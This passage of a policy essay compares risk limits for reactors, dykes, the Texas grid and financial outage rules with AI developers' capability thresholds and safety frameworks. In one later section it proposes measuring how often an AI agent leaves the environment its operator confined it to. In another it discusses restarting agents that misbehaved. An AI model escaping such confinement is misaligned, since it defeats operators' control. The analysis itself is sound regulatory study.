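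Engineers convert this into a standard for each stretch of dyke. Suppose that half the residents would leave before a breach and that the flood would kill 1% of those who stayed. A resident's chance of dying in a flood is then 0.5%, so the dyke's chance of failing may be at most 1 in 500 a year. The standard can be stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause heavy economic damage, and standards range from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. The standards do not follow a single slope, because the economic test compares the cost of a stronger dyke with the damage it would prevent.

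The older Dutch standards, drawn up after the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, specified the water level that a dyke had to withstand. Along the densely populated coast of Holland, this was the level expected once in 10,000 years. These standards were simple to check, but they didn't measure how likely a flood was, because water seeping under a dyke can make it collapse before the water reaches the design level. The Dutch took about half a century to replace these standards, which covered only one cause of failure, with standards for the overall probability of failure. AI developers' capability thresholds resemble the older Dutch standards.

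### Fukushima and limits that count deaths

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut the power for its cooling systems. Three of the six reactors melted down. The waves were about 14 metres high, while the plant's designers had allowed for less than six.

Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed very few people. The United Nations committee that studies radiation effects has found no harm to local residents' health that it can attribute directly to exposure, and the Japanese government has recognised one worker's death from lung cancer as related to the accident. But more than 150,000 people left their homes. The prefecture has recorded over 2,000 deaths from the strain of evacuation and displacement, although some of these people had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the radiation. More than a decade later, roughly 300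 square kilometres were still closed to residents.

A limit on radiation deaths does little to restrict accidents like Fukushima. Suppose an accident exposes people within ten miles of a plant to an average of 10 mSv, which is high for Fukushima evacuees. Each person then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer from the dose. The plant could have such an accident once every 250 years and still meet the NRC's cancer goal, or every year and still meet its goal for early deaths.

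The limit on core damage is 40 times as strict as the cancer goal in this example because it ignores what happens outside the plant. This apparently excessive strictness protects people's homes and land. ONR's societal limit also covers more than the American goals because it counts eventual deaths at long distances. If enough people receive small doses, the calculated number of deaths exceeds 100.

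Evacuation also distorts the calculated risk. ONR lets operators take account of measures that reduce the dose, if they can justify them. Moving people away quickly therefore improves a plant's calculated result, but a limit on radiation deaths does not include the deaths and losses caused by the move. ONR does list evacuation, relocation, food bans and land closures among its societal concerns, but it uses accidents with 100 or more deaths as the measure of all of them.

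Fukushima also exposed a weakness in limits per reactor. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five large ones had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 or so if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Both rates are worse than the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000, although the NRC supervised neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima, and five meltdowns are a small sample. Counting each meltdown separately overstates how often accidents have happened, while counting Fukushima once leaves out that one wave disabled three reactors. A regulator would need one limit on accidents per site and another on the number of reactors that a single cause can affect.

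### How American regulators dealt with contaminated land

The United States had no separate limit on land contamination, and the Fukushima accident raised the question of whether it should. In 2012, NRC staff gave the commissioners three options: leave the rules alone, improve the methods for estimating economic losses, or explore changes to the regulatory framework. The staff recommended improving the methods, and the commissioners agreed in March 2013. They held that economic consequences do not have the same standing as adequate protection of health and safety, which NRC must ensure regardless of cost. NRC would continue to count property damage when it compared the costs and benefits of further safety measures.

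The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended filtered vents for about 30 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. In a severe accident, operators could release pressure through the filter and keep most of the radioactive material off the surrounding land. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but asked for more study of the filters. They dropped the filter proposal in 2015, after the staff calculated that the risk of death near these plants was already far below the safety goals.

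A cost-benefit comparison counts the lost land, but it multiplies the loss by a very small frequency. Suppose a large release would cost $200 billion and happen once in a million years. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, or $8 million over 40 years. A $15 million filter would fail the test even if it prevented the whole loss. At a disproportion factor of ten, ONR's starting point for high risks, the same filter would pass easily. The American decision is reasonable if the frequency estimate is sound and people regard lost land as equivalent to its price. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the filter was worth buying on cost alone. Residents who can never go home might not accept that the price of the land makes up for losing it.

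ONR's new draft comes closer to a limit on long-lasting loss. In it, ONR expects designers to achieve the "practical elimination" of large releases, defined as those that would require protective action "not limited in time or geographical area", regardless of the number of deaths or the price of the land. The designer has to show that such a release is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. A calculated frequency is not enough without an engineering argument that doesn't rely on probabilities.

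### What carries over to AI

Critics of numerical limits for AI point out that a reactor has a known design, components with records of failure and a fixed site with known weather and neighbours. An AI model has none of these. Its developer may not know why it behaves as it does, people use it in ways nobody planned, and copies can run anywhere, so there is no site boundary at which to measure harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Behrens and Özcan, who think AI regulators should learn from other industries, agree that no other sector shares all of AI's important features. They stress that the harm may be hard to predict, be irreversible and cross borders.

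Supporters correctly reply that the first reactor limits also came before the evidence. American regulators, for instance, adopted their informal goal of one in ten million with far too little operating experience to confirm it, but they did not license reactors on that number. They required containment buildings, backup systems and distance from cities, and today's designers still have to pass tests that do not depend on frequency. The history supports publishing a limit early, while relying on other safeguards until someone can verify it.

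Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls rules "deterministic" if they assess safety without considering how likely an event is. Capability thresholds are deterministic in this sense. ONR allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, which is a reason to accept capability thresholds for now. Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive these thresholds from a limit on risk. They cite American nuclear regulators as a rare precedent for using a risk limit indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate. The analogy holds only in part, because an engineer can check the step from core damage to deaths with weather records and dose measurements, while the step from a model's test score to deaths depends largely on expert judgement.

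Zamalloa-Chion argues that limits in other industries are so low that failures basically never happen, and that the limit for a danger to all of humanity should be lower still. But he doesn't want AI companies to offer clever arguments that the chance of doom is one in ten billion, or regulators to demand such figures. He prefers abundant caution to precise estimates. This approach avoids invented numbers but gives regulators no way to decide when a developer has been cautious enough.

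Limits on events earlier in an accident sequence may help here, because evidence about them accumulates faster. Nuclear and dam safety limits cover core damage and dam failure even when nobody is hurt. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often an agent leaves the environment its operator has confined it to, whether or not it then causes harm. If 3,000 independent systems each ran for a year without such an escape, the operator could claim with about 95% confidence that the frequency was below 1 in 1,000 per system-year. But 3,000 copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same flaws, and a new version every six months would make some of the evidence out of date. The figure would be useful for faults that arise from local circumstances, but nearly useless for a flaw in the model itself.

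The rule for reactor modules addresses that weakness more directly. A regulator could require that no reasonably foreseeable fault disable more than a stated number of services. It could enforce part of this by examining which services depend on the same model, without knowing how often the model fails. Structural engineers also tighten their limits when damage can spread. The American standard that Zamalloa-Chion cites allows an ordinary building to suffer a failure that is neither sudden nor widespread about 3 times in 100,000 years. A failure that is both must be about 40 times rarer. A sudden failure gives people no time to get out, and a fault that spreads through automated systems in minutes similarly leaves operators little time to respond.

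ONR's definition of a large release could be adapted for irreversible losses. If thieves copy a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer can't say when the countermeasures will end or which countries will need them. People can recognise such a theft as an event to prevent without estimating the eventual deaths. Showing that the theft is extremely unlikely would be much harder than showing the same for a large release at a reactor, since thieves adapt and ONR itself excludes security threats from its numerical framework. The developer would have to rely mainly on showing that particular routes to the weights are closed.

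Nuclear practice on temporary risks also doesn't depend on good failure data. ONR tells inspectors not to accept averaging, or a short duration, as the sole justification for a period of heightened risk. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer couldn't justify a dangerous two-week test solely by arguing that the risk is small when averaged over a year. Nuclear operators have to explain why the risk is necessary, monitor the plant throughout, and consider how they would reverse the situation or recover control. Inspectors should also be wary of an operator who keeps extending the period because the work is late.

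Nuclear regulation applies to a fixed site, and an equivalent for AI is harder to find. ONR holds a nuclear licensee responsible for its site until the remaining radioactivity poses a yearly risk of death of less than one in a million to the most exposed person, which may take decades after the reactor closes. An AI developer can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, and its responsibility could end there. If it has published the weights, other people may run copies indefinitely, and the developer has no site to clean up and no way to bring the risk below any limit.

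## Limits on the length of outages in electricity and finance

Electricity companies and banks know they will have outages, unlike reactor and dam operators, who hope never to see the events their limits describe. Regulators of electricity and finance therefore also have to decide how long an outage may last. The grid standard that Texas adopted in August 2024 is a useful model for AI services because it limits the frequency, duration and size of outages separately.

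### The Texas blackout of 2021

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had to cut off customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Millions of people lost power, according to KERA News' *ERCOT* (2026), and Utility Dive reports almost 250 deaths in the state.

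Operators normally rotate such cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power for about an hour at a time. At the worst point in 2021, they had to cut about 20,000 megawatts (MW). After sparing the lines that fed hospitals and other critical customers, they had too few lines left to rotate, and many homes stayed dark for days. ERCOT's managers later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse, which could have taken weeks to repair.

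Counting events would not have given much warning of the 2021 blackout. ERCOT ordered rotating outages in 1989, 2006, 2011 and 2021, or four times in 32 years. That rate of one event in eight years is close to the American industry's usual target of one in ten. The state legislature responded to the blackout by ordering the Public Utility Commission of Texas, in Senate Bill 3, to set reliability requirements. The commissioners approved the standard on 29 August 2024, according to the American Public Power Association.

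### Frequency, duration and magnitude

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* limits the length of loss-of-load events, in which supply can't cover demand plus a minimum reserve and operators have to cut customers off.

| Feature of the event | Limit | Exceedance tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At most one event in ten years on average | None, because the limit is an average |
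| Duration | Less than 12 hours | 1% of simulations |
| Magnitude | Less than the load that operators can safely rotate | 1% of simulations |

An exceedance tolerance is the largest share of simulated cases in which an event may exceed the limit. *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy* (Warnken, 2024), by ERCOT's director of resource adequacy, equates a 1% tolerance with one day in 100 years. A grid that exactly met both the frequency and duration limits could therefore have one event a decade, and about one event in ten could last 12 hours or more.

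Warnken bases the extra magnitude limit on what operators can physically manage, and treats the extra duration limit as a policy decision about how long customers should have to wait. ERCOT (2026) proposed a magnitude limit of 13,988 MW for 2026, based on figures from the companies that run the transmission lines. The cuts in 2021 were about 43% larger than that limit.

The standard has no limit on expected unserved energy, the grid's version of expected loss, because, as Warnken notes, an average doesn't distinguish one long event from many short ones. ERCOT still uses it to estimate costs, at $35,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers don't receive. At that price, a 12-hour event at 13,988 MW would cost about $5.9 billion. Using a single price is a simplification, since customers' hourly costs change with the length of an outage.

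### How a simulation tests the limits

ERCOT uses a computer model to test whether long outages are rare enough, because observing the grid itself would take a century. The model combines the weather from a past year with a level of demand and a random set of power plant failures. It then compares supply with demand for each hour of the year and records when each shortage starts and ends and how many megawatts are missing. The model repeats this thousands of times with different values (ERCOT, 2024). In 10,000 simulated years, the frequency limit would allow 1,000 events, and up to 100 of the years could contain an event of 12 hours or more.

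The tolerance is useful because, without it, whether the grid passed would depend on how many years were simulated. Suppose the limit applied to the single worst case, and an event of 12 hours or more had a 1 in 2,000 chance each year. A test with 1,000 simulated years would miss the event 61% of the time, while a test with 20,000 would almost certainly find it. ERCOT's explainer omits the tolerance and describes the limit as applying to the maximum across all simulated outcomes, which is much stricter than the rule.

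Because of the tolerance, the standard doesn't limit how bad the worst 1% can be. Outages of 13 hours and 13 weeks count equally against the tolerance. *Utility Dive* quotes an objection, made while the commission was drafting the standard, that any threshold below the industry's usual one would need a reasoned justification. That objection concerned leniency in general, but it applies well to a tolerance, because a regulator has to explain why 1% is acceptable and 2% is not.

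A model can underestimate how long outages last if it assumes that each plant fails and recovers independently. Simulated shortages then tend to end quickly, whereas in a real storm many plants stay frozen at the same time. *September 2025 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2025), a set of slides for an ERCOT market committee, lists a project on the risk of long events. According to *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026), ERCOT has since improved how its model represents the length of weather-related failures at gas, coal and nuclear plants.

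### Failures A, B and C under the Texas limits

The hypothetical AI service from earlier sections can take the same test, with each simulation covering one year and outages striking independently.

| Failure | Events a year (limit 0.1) | Years with an outage of 12 hours or more (limit 1%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one hour | 10 | 0% | Breaks the frequency limit |
| B, 100 hours | 0.1 | 9.5% | Breaks the duration limit |
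| C, permanent | 0.000114 | 0.011% | Passes both |

A happens 100 times as often as the frequency limit allows, although none of its outages comes near 12 hours. B just meets the frequency limit but lasts too long in far too many years. The operator could fix B by making it about ten times rarer or by always restoring the service within 11 hours.

C passes easily because its yearly chance of permanent loss, 1.14 in 10,000, is about 88 times lower than the tolerance. The operator could therefore let permanent loss become 88 times more frequent and still comply. The chance of losing the service for good within 50 years would then be about 39%. If each permanent loss is counted as ten years of outage, the expected loss would be 876 hours a year, yet A fails the standard with an expected loss of ten hours a year.

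The magnitude limit doesn't rule out C either. Suppose the regulator ruled that no more than half of a service's users may be cut off at once. All three failures cut off everybody, so A and B would break this limit, but C would again fall within the 1%. Rotation is also a poor fit for a faulty model, because a provider can ration scarce computing power among customers but has nothing to ration if the model itself has failed.

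The verdicts change if the analyst counts days instead of events. ERCOT (2024), in the original version of its explainer, described the usual industry measure as the expected number of days a year with a shortage, whereas the Texas rule counts events. A 100-hour outage falls on at least five calendar days, so B would score at least 0.5 and exceed a limit of 0.1. C would also fail, with a score of 0.42 over a ten-year horizon. But a simulation that stops at the end of the year would count only about 183 days of C on average, giving a score of 0.02, so C would pass.

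The model might not produce C at all, because a failure that rare has only an 11% chance of appearing in 1,000 simulated years. More importantly, a model that compares supply with demand can only produce shortages. In a total collapse, which Texas narrowly avoided, the grid's frequency falls so far that power plants disconnect to avoid damage. The simulation omits such collapses because it is based on the assumption that operators cut enough load in time to prevent them. Similarly, an AI provider that simulated only shortages of computing power would never find a deleted model or a corrupted archive.

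A regulator could close the gap by setting smaller tolerances for longer outages, for example 1% for 12 hours, 0.1% for 100 hours and 0.001% for a permanent loss. This would be a stepped frequency–consequence limit like the one for British nuclear sites. C would then be about 11 times too frequent. Experience alone couldn't prove that a system meets the 0.001% tolerance, so the operator would also need physical evidence, such as backups that no single fault or employee can erase.

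### Disputes over the assumptions

Whether a power system meets a 1% tolerance depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives a few bad winters. If the model used 40 past years of weather and treated them as equally likely, each year would have a weight of 2.5%. A single winter in which long outages occurred in more than 40% of the simulations would then exceed the tolerance by itself.

ERCOT proposed giving recent years more weight. *February 2025 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026) describes a trial in which this lowered the expected number of events, because the severe winters of 1983 and 1989 counted for less. Heavier weights on 2011, 2021 and other bad recent years offset only part of the reduction. When the commission asked for comments on the method, nine of the 11 parties that answered opposed it. Some wanted meteorologists to estimate the probabilities, and others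 wanted to change the weights of only the most extreme years. Another commenter asked the commission to check how many extreme events the simulation contains and to adjust the number by hand if they skew the results. This would be defensible if the model overestimated such events, but it would also let a regulator remove the cases that the duration limit is meant to catch.

Another dispute concerned how well the cold-weather protection now required at power plants works. ERCOT had assumed that it prevents 85% of weather-related failures, and proposed a lower figure for extreme temperatures. Seven of the 12 parties that responded disagreed, several of them because plants had performed well in a recent winter storm. A few suggested raising the figure to as much as 95%, which would cut the assumed share of failures that still occur from 15% to 5%. Weather-related failures were the main cause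 of the 2021 blackout.

Demand is even less certain. According to KERA News, ERCOT forecast in April 2026 that demand would reach 367,790 MW by 2032, a figure regulators considered almost certainly flawed, but by July its chief executive expected roughly 175,000 MW. Most of the uncertainty comes from data centres that may never be built. ERCOT officials expect a pause on new data centre connections to affect the forecast and the reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

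New Texas laws require data centres to disconnect when the grid is under strain. These disconnections may not count as outages, because a loss-of-load event covers only demand that is not voluntarily curtailable. If ERCOT treats data centres as curtailable, it could meet its limits partly by cutting off the computers that run AI services. Backup generators would keep many of these computers running, but if an AI service did stop, the interruption would not count towards the limits.

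The standard also leaves out outages caused by damaged power lines, even though Hurricane Beryl had left some Houston customers without electricity for more than a week in July 2024, seven weeks before the vote. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a limit that covers outages caused by overloaded servers but not those caused by faulty software updates.

### Impact tolerances in British finance

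British financial regulators require firms to assume that disruption will happen, and don't try to calculate how often. Under rules that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in 2021, a firm must identify its important business services, such as payments or cash withdrawals, and set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the longest or largest disruption it may plan to allow. The firm must express the tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected.

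The FCA wants the tolerance set at the point where customers would suffer intolerable harm, while the Bank of England's supervisors focus on the firm's soundness and the stability of the financial system. A large bank may therefore have two tolerances for the same service, perhaps one day for harm to customers and two days for harm to the system. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

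With a tolerance of 24 hours, A passes even at ten outages a year, because the limit applies to each disruption separately. B fails, and so does C if the firm includes it among its scenarios, because a service that never returns exceeds any time limit. The firm could object that an event expected once in 8,800 years is not plausible. The result would then depend on frequency through the word "plausible", but the rule has no stated percentage like the one that lets outsiders check the Texas result.

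The Texas rule limits how often short outages happen but allows a permanent loss if it is rare enough. An impact tolerance doesn't limit how often outages happen, but it requires the firm to plan for recovery even when nobody can estimate their frequency. An AI developer with no history of long outages could set an impact tolerance now and test it by switching off its main system and timing how long customers wait. The result would depend on the developer choosing a tolerance that reflects customers' needs, because British firms set their own tolerances and generally don't publish them.

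### Two hours to recover

Payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories have a stricter aim. These institutions, known as financial market infrastructure, settle trades and payments for everyone else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted trading in New York, American regulators asked the core clearing and settlement organisations to aim to recover within two hours. In 2012, international standard-setters for payments and securities markets said that critical computer systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption and that settlement should finish by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. European rules also require clearing houses to plan to recover within two hours.

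Losses from a payment system outage rise steeply at the end of the day. A bank that expects $1 billion from the system in the morning can usually wait until the afternoon. If the money hasn't arrived by the close, the bank may be unable to pay others, who may then fail to pay a third group.

After a cyberattack, restoring service quickly can conflict with avoiding irreversible loss. If intruders have altered the records, restarting within two hours could spread false balances to hundreds of banks and turn a temporary outage into errors that nobody can fully undo. In their 2016 guidance on cyber resilience, the standard-setters kept the two-hour aim but told operators to use judgement and not to resume if that would increase the danger. The same conflict would arise with AI agents that can send payments or change databases. A strict limit on duration would press the provider to restart the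 agents before it knew why they had misbehaved. A rule for agents should therefore let the provider exceed the limit when it can show that an early restart risks irreversible harm.

### Duties to report long outages

The European Union (EU) also uses the length of an outage to decide when a company must report it to the authorities. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) covers a wider range of essential sectors, and a 2024 regulation under it sets detailed reporting criteria for cloud providers and other digital services.

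| Law | Who reports | Duration trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms | Downtime of more than 2 hours in a service that supports a critical or important function, or an incident of more than 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers | Complete unavailability for more than 30 minutes |

To count as major under DORA, an incident that meets the duration trigger must also affect critical services and generally meet at least one other threshold, such as affecting more than a tenth of the clients who use the service or costing over €100,000. The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A cloud provider must also report a partial outage of more than an hour if it affects over 5% of its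 EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.

A cloud provider with failure A would have to report all ten of its yearly outages under NIS2. At a bank, none of these outages would reach DORA's two-hour trigger, but the bank has to consider repeated incidents together if they share an apparent cause and happen at least twice in six months. Failures B and C would exceed the duration triggers in both laws.

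None of these reports makes the outage unlawful. A company could have a three-hour outage every week and comply with the reporting rules by sending the forms on time, although it might break other duties to manage its risks. A reporting trigger is therefore not a risk acceptance criterion, but the reports supply the evidence needed for one. After a few years of reports, a regulator could estimate how often outages of more than two hours happen and how many share a supplier. It would learn very little about C, because a permanent loss is reported only after it has happened.

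### Whether the limits changed behaviour

The Texas standard has so far affected planning more than the grid itself. In the trial of ERCOT's new weather weights, consultants estimated that the grid needed another 15,000 MW of "perfect capacity", meaning plants that never fail, to meet all three limits in 2026. That is about 16% of the record demand set in July. Hanson, Lackey and Warnken (2026), in *July 2026 Update to WMS*, report that ERCOT used the trial to raise its provisional target for spare capacity from 13.75% to 22% in summer and 20% in winter. In July, ERCOT and the commission's staff were still revising the schedule and assumptions for the first official assessment.

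Texas power plants have performed better since 2021, but other causes explain this more directly. The legislature separately required generators to protect their equipment against extreme weather, and investors built large amounts of solar power and batteries. Warnken and Olson report that Winter Storm Fern led to no rotating outages in January 2026. But demand during the storm peaked at 75,572 MW, below the winter record of 80,560 MW. The advocacy group Life:Powered argues in *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* that demand above 80,000 MW would have drained the batteries and forced outages. Its forecast of the reserve margin for January 2027 depends heavily on how much batteries can supply at the critical hour. The margin is 6.7% if they can supply 26% of their capacity, but about 10% with ERCOT's figure of 58%.

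The consequences of failing the test are also mild. ERCOT would have to propose changes to the electricity market and estimate their costs, an independent monitor would review them, and the commission would decide whether to act. The commission's staff had argued during drafting that a planned payment scheme for generators would work only if the standard were mandatory.

The evidence on whether financial firms can keep outages short is mixed. The House of Commons Treasury Committee collected figures from nine large British banks and building societies, which had 158 computer failures lasting at least 803 hours in total between January 2023 and February 2025. The average failure lasted about five hours. These figures end just before firms had to be able to stay within their impact tolerances, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether firms have since met the requirement. A 2022 review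 by the international standard-setters found that a few market infrastructures still lacked adequate plans to recover from a cyberattack within two hours, a decade after that aim became an international standard. Having a plan doesn't guarantee a quick recovery either. The Bank of England's payment system was down for about nine hours in October 2014.

### AI companies as critical suppliers

Banks increasingly depend on a few technology companies, and regulators have started to supervise some of these companies directly. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Supervisors can inspect listed suppliers, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate, but designation doesn't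 limit how long their outages can last.

Britain's rules for critical third parties require each designated supplier to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for the services on which the financial system depends. The regime began in January 2025, and the Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. A year later, the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

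NIS2's 30-minute trigger may apply to AI companies sooner. The directive doesn't list AI developers, but a model that customers use over the internet probably counts as a cloud service if it meets the legal definition. The developer would then have to report long outages, but not to prevent them.

For now, outage limits mostly affect AI developers through their customers. A British bank that uses a model to approve payments must stay within its impact tolerance even if the model's developer has an outage, so it needs a substitute or a way to work without the model. This gives the bank a reason to demand faster recovery or buy from two suppliers. But each bank checks only its own services. If 50 banks with the same main supplier also choose the same backup, each bank's plan may look sound, but the backup could be overloaded when the main supplier fails and all 50 switch at once.

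## Limits in AI developers' safety frameworks, AI law and research proposals

AI developers set limits for themselves in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. These documents concern extreme harms, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and hardly deal with outages. They mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its model Astra met this threshold in September 2026 because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes an ability and doesn't specify how many attacks a year, or how much damage, would be acceptable.

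### Why developers test capabilities

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, by risk estimates or in other ways. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, because a developer can give a model 100 hacking tasks and count how many it solves. To estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would have succeeded without it, and how well their victims defend themselves.

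Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is even easier to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect guide to risk and would use it only to select models for closer examination. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

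Developers usually pair a capability threshold with a second test. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes "enabling capability thresholds", which identify abilities that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. Developers then apply "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" before going ahead. This second type is closer to a risk acceptance criterion because it takes safeguards into account, but developers still need some idea of how much risk may remain.

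### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first set a limit on risk, then model how the AI system could cause harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. The developer can then base most decisions on tests of capabilities and safeguards.

Suppose the limit for a new model is 0.001 additional successful billion-dollar cyberattacks a year. The developer assumes in its risk model that 20 criminal groups would each use the AI model for one attempt a year, and that a certain level of hacking ability in the AI model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 2,000. Without safeguards, the AI model would add 20 × 1/2,000 = 0.01 attacks a year, ten times the limit. The developer therefore makes that level of ability its capability threshold and requires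 safeguards that prevent at least 90% of the added attacks.

The same method can require stricter safeguards against permanent losses. If a regulator allowed attacks that destroy records only a tenth as often as attacks that interrupt a service, safeguards would have to prevent 99% of the destructive attacks. A capability threshold alone does not capture this difference, because a model may need the same hacking skills for both kinds of attack.

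The result holds only if the assumptions do. If 200 groups started using the model instead of 20, it would add 0.01 attacks a year despite the safeguards, with no change in its test scores. The developer would have to monitor the number of attackers as well as the model.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to write the limit down in advance. Doing so makes it harder for a developer to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how profitable the model could be. It also avoids committing to a particular safeguard too early, since the developer can switch to another that keeps the risk below the same limit. But they note that a general-purpose model has many beneficial and harmful uses, so anyone setting the limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the safeguards may cost.

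### What capability thresholds leave out

Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often leave out external factors such as the threat landscape, which makes safeguards harder to justify. The thresholds also work poorly for some harms. A test of chemistry knowledge may give some information about weapons risk, but violations of fundamental rights depend heavily on who uses a system and on whom they use it.

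Developers also apply their thresholds differently. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's as tripwires, where crossing one has consequences such as withholding a model or stopping development. OpenAI and Anthropic have used theirs more like ladders, with stronger safeguards at each step. An outsider who reads that a model has crossed a company's threshold therefore can't tell whether the company will stop or continue with stronger safeguards.

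Companies also often set thresholds without a safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. If tests typically miss ten tasks that the model could solve with better prompting, and new tools could add another ten after release, the developer should act at a score of 30. Waiting for a score of 50 would be too late, even if the developer is right about what level of ability is dangerous.

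Most frameworks also assess each kind of risk separately, so Okrent's objection that many small allowances can add up to a large risk applies to them. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle from older risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an increase in one risk may be acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much. This works for risks of the same kind, but for an irreversible loss it raises Sunstein's problem of irreplaceable things, because fewer outages don't make up for a permanently lost archive.

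### Risk compared with rivals

Ziosi and colleagues warn that measuring only marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline, can hide a rising total. European transport regulation makes a similar comparison under a principle known as GAMAB, which allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. For AI, comparing a model with rivals' models makes it easier for total risk to rise unnoticed, because every release can become part of the next company's baseline.

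The comparison has some merit for misuse. If ten companies offer models that could all help the same terrorist group, and the group needs only one, the tenth model adds little danger. But withdrawing any one of the ten would also remove little danger, so each company could conclude that its contribution was close to zero while the total stayed high. Accidents are different because each company's chance of losing control of its model adds to the total risk, whatever its rivals do.

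OpenAI's policy allows this kind of comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is still a judgement about added risk, so it can't by itself stop several companies from relaxing their standards one after another.

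Anthropic's latest policy also depends on competitors' progress. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the rule unpredictable as a limit on risk, because the same risk estimate could lead to a pause one month but not the next, depending on a rival's progress. A company can argue, however, that its pause would achieve little if a less careful rival built the same system anyway.

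### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes capabilities whose risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI. This baseline stays fixed when rivals release new models.

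A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if no feasible measure can remedy it. Either condition is enough, and the table shows how this affects harms that meet the other four criteria.

| | People can remedy the harm | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm immediately | Tracked | Tracked |
| The harm builds up slowly | Not tracked | Tracked |

OpenAI's test therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. It includes an attack that causes enormous damage in an hour, even if engineers can repair everything within a week. It also treats failures A, B and C alike, because users notice all three immediately. A's one-hour outages would normally be excluded as not severe enough, but the test doesn't give a permanent harm more weight than an immediate, repairable one.

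In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to requiring all five criteria at once. The last criterion, which Meta had proposed first, is the only technical reason the blogger could find for leaving persuasion out of the tracked capabilities. A persuasive model might change people's beliefs over months, and someone could in principle correct those beliefs. The blogger worries that OpenAI would postpone dealing with such a danger until it was too late.

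A remedy for a slow harm doesn't help if nobody notices the harm in time. Suppose a loss of trust in elections becomes visible only after two years, but an effective response has to begin within 18 months. The harm is then permanent in practice, even though it could have been remedied at the start. Comparing the time people need to detect and respond to a harm with the time before it becomes irreversible would therefore be a better test than asking whether a remedy exists.

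OpenAI is changing its safety framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August, but the company still applied the existing framework to Astra in September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also draws attention to the risks of training and testing powerful models internally. A limit that applies only at release would not cover those risks.

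### How specific the frameworks are

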